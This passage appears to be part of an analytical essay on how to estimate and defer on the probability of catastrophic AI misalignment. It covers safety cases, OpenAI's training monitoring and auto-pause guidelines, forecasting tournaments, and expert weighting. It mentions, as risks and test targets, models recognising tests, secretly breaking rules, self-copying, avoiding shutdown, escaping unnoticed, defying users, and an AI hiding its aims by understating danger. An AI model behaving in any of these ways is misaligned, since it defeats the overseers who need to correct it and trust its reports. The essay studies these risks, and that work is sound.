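A safety case depends on how sure its authors are of each claim, even if it contains no probability. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one weak link can undermine the whole argument, and that assessors may define the context so narrowly that they exclude awkward risks. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each deserves 95% confidence, together they deserve only about 60%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) addresses how to combine confidence in the parts, which is still a research question.

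OpenAI adopted the idea for training its models in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

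The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* describes the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects serious misbehaviour. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this recognition blocks further progress. This addresses the main weakness of test results as evidence for claim 3. But the guidelines don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company, where a system would have more access to the world. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

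The value of a safety case also depends on who can reject it. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, says that the company and its competitors lack the redundancy and rigour of nuclear plants. By November 2026 OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, with oversight from its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its own staff can stop a release. NASA also held formal reviews before each flight, but Feynman found that their criteria gradually became less strict, often through seemingly logical arguments, because engineers couldn't meet the original standards in time for scheduled launches.

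## Forecasters with a proven record

Few security specialists or safety engineers have published probabilities that outsiders can compare with what happened. Superforecasters have, so they come closest to having the track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. Without claiming special knowledge of AI, they argue that skill at weighing evidence transfers between subjects, so someone who has judged elections and wars well will probably judge AI well too.

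### The case for general skill

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, who beat even professional intelligence analysts, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). Tetlock and Mellers called the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and had them work together in teams. After interviewing them, Tetlock concluded that their approach to a question mattered more than their expertise in its subject. The combined forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of regular forecasters (lower is better), according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

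Some of their habits look useful for estimating a small risk. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) summarises research in which the best forecasters revised their forecasts more often than other people and by smaller amounts. Superforecasters often used single percentage points, while typical forecasters favoured multiples of 10%, which makes it hard to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one.

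Tournaments offer unusually good conditions for learning. The organisers write questions with clear answers, and forecasters find out how accurate they were. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* warns that such questions don't represent messy real-world ones. Superforecasters have had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skill requires, but not on anything much like AI catastrophe.

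Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists anyway. His argument is about engineered pandemics but would apply just as well to AI. He argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them, and nothing in a specialist's work necessarily corrects the pessimism. A superforecaster who is generally too optimistic loses points whenever an optimistic forecast fails, and Clancy can't see why excessive optimism about catastrophes would help anyone succeed in tournaments. He thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right about biological risk and the specialists are wrong.

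He supports this with a question from the 2022 tournament about natural disasters, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, that would kill more than 10% of people within five years. Opinions about AI should hardly affect the answer, yet the third of participants who worried most about AI put the chance by 2100 at 0.14%, and the third who worried least put it at 0.01%. General pessimism or optimism therefore seems to influence people's answers. The pattern doesn't show which group is biased, though. Comparing both figures with geological and astronomical evidence of how often such disasters happen would have been a better test.

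### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Accounts differ on whether 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, or the reverse. The organisers' breakdown lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, which adds up to 80 experts and leaves 89 superforecasters.

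The organisers recruited experts through universities, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then judged the applicants by their publications and work history. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought a respectable publication had been enough to qualify as an expert. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he said he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", and that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with.

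The organisers divided the participants into groups, so McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of them, and those he met may have been unrepresentative. If his impression was right, the experts' figures reflect the views of people who study risk more than those of people who build AI. But experts with better credentials might not have given lower figures. The published AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to a similar question.

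Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally they showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the organisers instead offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

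These were the final medians on AI. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Both events differ somewhat from catastrophic misalignment, because they include disasters in which people misuse AI and leave out a future in which AI systems take control but nearly everyone survives.

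Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough idea of where the groups disagree. If AI caused a catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply an 18% chance that it would amount to extinction, and the experts' figures imply 25%. The groups therefore almost agree about how complete such a catastrophe would be, and disagree mainly about whether AI will cause one at all. (Dividing medians is only approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

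Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as there is for global warming and for official declarations of health emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI takeover. This is roughly what one would expect if both groups could use data well but neither had a method for forecasting without it.

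### Predicting one another

The prizes for predicting other participants used a method called reciprocal scoring. Suppose researchers ask two separate groups for the probability of an event that nobody can check. Each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median answer. If members of one group expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same, because the truth is where they expect the other group's answer to be.

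*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that people have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first assumption for AI catastrophe because there is so little evidence to work on. The second was reasonable in 2022 but is less so now that anyone can look up the tournament's medians, since a future participant could do quite well by answering 0.38% without thinking about AI.

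Another reason Clancy prefers low estimates is that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower ones, and he treats that skill as a sign of understanding their arguments. By this measure, the most accurate fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the least accurate fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

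Part of this has a less flattering explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual opinion will predict other people's opinions badly, whether or not their own is correct. Someone who gives a 32% chance of extinction disagrees with nearly everyone else, and would score badly even with excellent reasons. This can't explain everything, because the best predictors in both groups also gave estimates well below their own group's median, which was about 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Clancy's evidence is therefore worth something, but less than the size of the differences suggests.

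### Why nobody converged

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon, than if they methodically weigh evidence about the distant future. They found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

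The first finding is weak support for this explanation, because someone who thinks that only far more capable systems will be dangerous would honestly give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second finding is harder to explain by such a belief, since being wrong about other people's opinions is an error. But the explanation ought to apply to both sides, because a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% won't soon be proved wrong either.

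McCluskey had a more practical explanation. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more, so discussions rarely reached the main source of a disagreement. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier episodes that had ended in disappointment. One found it deeply mysterious how a machine could understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

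Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction do not seem to come mainly from doubts about AI's power. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board, would exist by 2070, their median estimate rose only from 0.38% to 1%, so most of them apparently think humanity would survive AGI.

The tournament also ended just before ChatGPT came out. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the organisers asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

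### The first results

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

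The experts were less wrong about AI, however. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
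| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four outcomes by itself favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the outcomes are not independent. They are close to being a single surprise, that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. The outcomes are still evidence that experts understood something about AI progress that superforecasters didn't.

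*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks that Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. In the first year, professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine-learning researchers improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd, whose members have no official title, did as well as Steinhardt himself, and their predictions and his were the best calibrated.

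Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have been more accurate on AI because they knew more about it, or because they tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study and AI happened to progress quickly this decade.

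Two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters in either group. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

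The most important result for estimating AI catastrophe is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks. So we can't use accuracy to rank their estimates of extinction risk. The test was small, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so it could have missed a modest relationship. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

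Clancy called the evidence on track records "scant" in his report, which predates these results. In one study he cites, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at predicting the effects of aid programmes several years ahead, but superforecasters were better at judging how uncertain to be. In another, specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. The specialists seem to have been too pessimistic, though there would have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none even if 2.75 had been the right number to expect.

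### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about it, and all were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the two groups does not show how divided opinion is in general.

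Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI had started to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

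Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the disagreement this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves autonomously and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that a typical pair of opponents would expect the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

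They give an example of a fairly informative question for each side. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it didn't happen, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% would move to 3.4% if the answer to their question were yes and to 0.4% if it were no. Even after a surprising answer, neither person would be near the other's starting point.

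The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, since the sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments. The incidents of 2026 are at least partly the sort of demonstration they asked for. Asking the same sceptics the same questions now would be an easy way to learn whether they update as they said they would.

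How capable AI will become by 2100 was not the main dispute. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then at about 90%. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, which is close to Carlsmith's claim 3
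- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger, which bears on claims 4 and 5

The third may partly depend on the definition of existential catastrophe. An AI system that took permanent control and left most people alive would not have counted as one in this study, but it would in Carlsmith's.

The two groups differed greatly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included a halving of the population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their estimate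 of 0.12%. Some of that difference comes from the broader set of outcomes, and the rest from the sceptics expecting the danger to come later.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that were more about how the world works than about AI. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The sceptics' assumption would have led to accurate forecasts about hydrogen and inaccurate ones about the Mathematical Olympiad.

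Concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested that this might be because anyone who predicts a break with the past has precedent against them and must rely on theory. Another reader thought that was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records is a very strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough.

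That reply would be stronger if someone had shown that people with good predictive records are also good at judging long arguments. But the 9 superforecasters spent longer on the arguments than most of their opponents did and had no obvious prior reason to find them convincing, so they are unusually good examples of what an outsider should look for. The lack of movement in their forecasts is some evidence against the higher estimates. It would be stronger evidence if they had been a random sample of superforecasters, but the organisers chose them because they were sceptical.

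### Can a record show skill with rare events?

Even a long record might not show who is good at estimating small risks. In the essay that calls such estimates too unreliable for policy, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the exact probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true figure, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F gets the better score.

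Their reasoning is that G's average score is worse than F's by about 0.01² (0.0001) on the logarithmic score and 0.01³ (0.000001) on the Brier score. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 per question to each forecaster's score, so an average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N). This has to be much smaller than the gap between the forecasters' scores, so N must be on the order of 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ (100 million) for the logarithmic score and 1 ÷ 0.01⁶ (1 trillion) for the Brier score.

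In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, though, F and G answer different sets of questions, and nearly all the luck comes from which questions each gets and how those turn out. In a tournament, people answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to the 99% of questions with a true probability of at least 1%, and the luck on those would cancel exactly when their scores are compared. The calculation below changes the example so that F and G answer the same questions, so its results are not Narayanan and Kapoor's.

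On a question with a true probability p below 1%, G does worse than F by an expected amount of:

Brier score: (0.01 − p)²

Logarithmic score: p × ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99)

On every other question the difference is zero. Averaging over all the questions gives the typical gap, and the same method gives its variance. The number of questions needed is then:

N = 1.645² × variance of the gap ÷ (average gap)²

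The 1.645 appears because a quantity that follows a bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average only 5% of the time.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per question | 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 | 0.01³ ÷ 3 = 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the gap per question | about 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 | about 0.01⁴ ÷ 3 = 0.0000000033 |
| Shared questions needed | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
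| Of these, questions with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for separate questions | about 100,000,000 | about 1,000,000,000,000 |

The bell curve is only an approximation here, because the result depends on the four to six rare events expected to happen. Allowing for this raises the totals to roughly 140,000 and 100,000, which are still smaller than the original figures by a factor of about 700 for the logarithmic score and ten million for the Brier score.

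Only the rare-event questions help detect this kind of overestimation, so an organiser could ask only about very unlikely events, using 1,000 to 1,400 questions. Nobody knows the true probabilities in advance, but it isn't hard to write questions about events that look very unlikely. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the overestimation is "empirically undetectable".

They are right about forecasters' current records. In their example, a person who has answered 500 ordinary questions would have faced about five rare ones, and the 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions. Records that small can't show whether someone says 1% when the true probability is 0.1%.

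Scores can't reliably show that a forecaster underestimates rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scoring is extremely sensitive to such underestimates, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. But few careful forecasters say 0%. If a tournament includes 50 questions about independent events that each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. In that case, someone who said 0.1% every time will outscore someone who correctly said 1%.

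This weakens Clancy's argument that feedback corrects forecasters who are too optimistic. Feedback does correct optimism about ordinary events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold. But over a few years, someone who underestimates the risk of rare disasters will usually score slightly better than someone who estimates it correctly. Tournaments may therefore select people who underestimate disasters, just as the field of AI risk may select people who overestimate them, though nobody knows how large either effect is.

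Even a long record of forecasting rare events may not show who is better at estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. If there were 112 independent dangers just like AI catastrophe and none of them happened, that would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by about 20 to 1. Choosing between the two groups therefore wouldn't take many questions, but the questions would have to be like the one about AI. Skill at estimating the chance of an earthquake or a coup next month may not carry over to a technology that has no precedent.

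### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system could carefully answer 100,000 questions, which no human could do. Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook already publishes AI systems' estimates of the risk of AI disasters, so these systems are in a sense a new group of candidates for expert status.

When researchers say that an AI system forecasts as well as a superforecaster, they usually mean that it matches the combined forecasts of a group of expert forecasters, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). One comparison on Metaculus tested a combination of the best AI systems against about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions, which is enough to compare general accuracy but far too few to test judgement of rare events. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that individual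 models were roughly equal to a human crowd, but that expert forecasters as a group were still clearly better. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result may now be different.

An AI system's estimate of the danger from AI may not be independent of the experts' estimates, however good the system's record. These systems learn from human writing, which includes the published estimates of Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and the 2022 tournament. If a model's estimate is 3%, it may be repeating the experts' median, and its agreement with them would then add almost no evidence, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower.

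An AI system that forecasts this risk would be judging a danger it might itself pose. A system with aims its makers didn't intend, and enough understanding of its situation to hide them, would have a reason to call the danger small. A reassuring estimate is therefore about as likely to come from such a system as from a harmless one, and an outsider should give it very little weight. An alarming estimate would be harder to dismiss on those grounds, though the system might still be repeating something it had read.

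## Whom to defer to when expertise is partial or absent

No group of people or AI systems has a track record showing it can estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment, but several groups know things that bear on it. An outsider could adopt one group's estimate, combine several groups' estimates, or ask a different group about each step of the argument. They could also make their own estimate, use a wide range instead of a single number, or look for decisions that don't depend on the number.

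### Trusting your own reasoning

Even if nobody is an expert, an outsider's opinion is less reliable than a researcher's, because the reasons for doubting researchers apply even more to outsiders. Someone who spends a weekend on the arguments has had no more feedback than an alignment researcher, has no better method, and knows less about nearly every field involved. In the discussion of his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel compares the outsider's position to having ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology. He wouldn't spend them learning the chemistry, and he definitely wouldn't ignore people who had already thought about the question.

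Elga has a more formal argument against trusting yourself too much. Suppose you watch a horse race with a friend whom you consider as good a judge as you are. You are confident that horse A won, and she is equally confident that horse B did. Elga's "equal weight view" is that you should think the two of you are equally likely to be right. If you could instead be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, you could become almost certain that you were the better judge by comparing verdicts over many races without learning any of the results, which Elga considers absurd.

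Elga's view also applies to people you consider better or worse judges than yourself. You ask who you would have expected to be right if you disagreed, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. Most people who had never studied AI would have expected researchers who had studied it for years to know better. On this view, they should still expect that after reading a persuasive book, unless they also learn something about the researchers from it.

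He allows you to dismiss answers that seem insane. If you calculate your share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you can be confident that she is wrong, because you would have expected an answer that absurd to be a mistake. It is harder to dismiss Yampolskiy's 99% or LeCun's near-zero on the same grounds, because people lack the practice at spotting absurd probabilities of AI catastrophe that they have with restaurant bills.

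The equal weight view seems to imply that the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament should have moved much closer together than they did. Elga explains such cases with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann thinks Beth has a poor record on closely related questions and doesn't consider her an equally good judge of this one. Similarly, an alignment researcher who thinks LeCun is wrong about what neural networks can do, and about how systems acquire goals, has a reason to discount his estimate of the risk, and LeCun has the same kind of reason to discount the researcher's.

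This explanation helps experts more than outsiders, because an outsider with no opinion on the related questions has no such reason to discount either side and so should listen to both. Elga also accepts that the people we consider our equals on a controversial question will mostly be those who already agree with us, which seems uncomfortably similar to Nguyen's echo chamber.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out a problem with the equal weight view. Not every philosopher accepts it, so it seems that anyone who does must become less confident in it. The view is still a useful warning against treating a disagreement as evidence of your own good judgement.

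Thinking for yourself is useful even if you shouldn't act on the result, because someone who only repeats other people's estimates adds no information, like the blind follower in Goldman's example. In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes the credence your own reasoning supports from the one you hold after taking other people's opinions into account. Reporting the first keeps a debate from filling up with people who defer to one another, but the second is usually the better guide for decisions.

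### Following one adviser

The case for following a single adviser is strongest when one person has thought about the question far more than anyone else, and Yudkowsky has a good claim to be that person. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that his estimate deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

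Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's earlier predictions as evidence. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI system that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined that a few programmers with little computing power would have a key insight, and that their system would then improve itself and soon transform the world. AI progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

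Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose the worst examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Ngo objects that almost everyone else lacks a mixed record only because they never made bold claims. He thinks "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that judging people this way rewards those who stay quiet. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's, while correcting for overconfidence.

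Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, but he still denied that being first makes someone a reliable judge. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and may have been early because they were too confident. Sceptics who were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

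Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but how far to defer to his probability depends on how well calibrated he is, and his failed predictions are evidence about that. They are not strong evidence, because there are few of them and Garfinkel picked them. But the nanotechnology prediction was very similar to the one about AI, since in both cases he thought a new technology would soon kill everyone by default.

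Deferring to a group is safer than deferring to one person, though each group has a known reason to be biased. Alignment research attracts people who are already worried, and short forecasting tournaments may reward people who underestimate rare disasters. Garfinkel thinks that averaging the views of everyone who has thought seriously about AI risk would be "better, but still far-from-optimal". Some of these people deserve more weight than others, and the group as a whole may be too worried because of who chooses to think about the subject. His own estimate was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for this century.

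### Combining estimates

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. An outsider who respects both groups could combine these figures in two common ways.

The plain average is (2.13% + 12%) ÷ 2, or about 7.1%. This is the right answer if you think exactly one group has the credence you should adopt and you have no idea which.

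The other method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The superforecasters' odds are 0.0213 ÷ 0.9787, or 0.0218, and the experts' are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. The square root of their product is 0.0545, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.2%. One advantage of this method is that the result is the same whether you combine the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. If an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, everyone's odds double when it happens, and so does the geometric mean. The plain average depends slightly on the order.

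The two methods differ by about two percentage points here. Suppose the outsider then adds a third, hypothetical group whose median is 30%, which was also the median answer to a different question in Bensinger's survey of alignment researchers.

| Whose estimates count | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%) | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Both, and a group at 30% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
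| Both, and a group at 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Adding the worried group roughly doubles both results, so who counts matters more than which formula is used. Adding a very sceptical group instead makes the formula matter more, because the geometric mean is very sensitive to figures close to zero. If one adviser said exactly 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever anyone else said.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* casts doubt on whether combining forecasts helps at all, since most forecasters may share the same biases. Combining forecasts helped on the tournament questions that now have answers, but nobody can check whether it helps with AI catastrophe.

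### Testing the experts

According to *Expert Elicitation*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, people need expert judgement most when data and models are missing, which also makes the judgement hard to check. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on other questions from their field with known answers, then gives more weight to those who do well.

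Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how it works:

1. Analysts find questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, but which the experts can't look up.
2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
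3. Analysts score the expert's statistical accuracy. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall below the range, one above it, and nine in each half of it.
4. They also score how informative the answers are, because anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts with poor enough accuracy can get no weight at all.

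The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Suppose an expert's ranges miss ten of the 20 answers, five on each side, and the other ten answers fall evenly inside. By my calculation from Cooke's formula, the score is about 0.00014, so this expert would have almost no influence.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies that weighted a total of 516 experts by their performance on test questions. The subjects included volcanoes, ice sheets, terrorism and geopolitics. Only 133 of the experts passed a conventional test of calibration, but most panels had at least one or two who did. The reviewers calculated weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the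 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, though its statistical accuracy was slightly worse.

Cooke and his colleagues also checked whether differences between experts were due to luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke has an interest in his own method, but this is good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than their colleagues, and that testing can identify them.

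Nobody seems to have used the method on catastrophic misalignment. Test questions for it might look like this:

| Carlsmith's claim | Possible test question | Link to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible | How long a task will the best model complete half the time in a year? | Close |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | What share of large companies will use AI agents in a year? | Close |
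| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | In what share of test runs will a company's next model secretly break a rule? | Indirect, because the model may recognise the test |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | How many new cases of agents defying their users will METR record in six months? | Partial, because the damage is far smaller |
| 5. Humans fail to regain control | How many hours will the next escaped agent run before anyone notices? | Weak, because people have regained control so far |
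| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | None | None |

Hanea and Nane consider predictions about the subject itself the best questions for testing experts, and past results from a neighbouring subject a last resort. In their example, a parasite had been newly found in one species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the original species. Questions about present AI systems would similarly test experts on a neighbouring subject, but future systems may differ from present ones much more than one oyster species differs from another. Hanea and Nane say we do not yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

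They also recommend asking test questions in the same form as the real question, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Cooke's experts estimate quantities, but no one will ever measure the probability of a single catastrophe.

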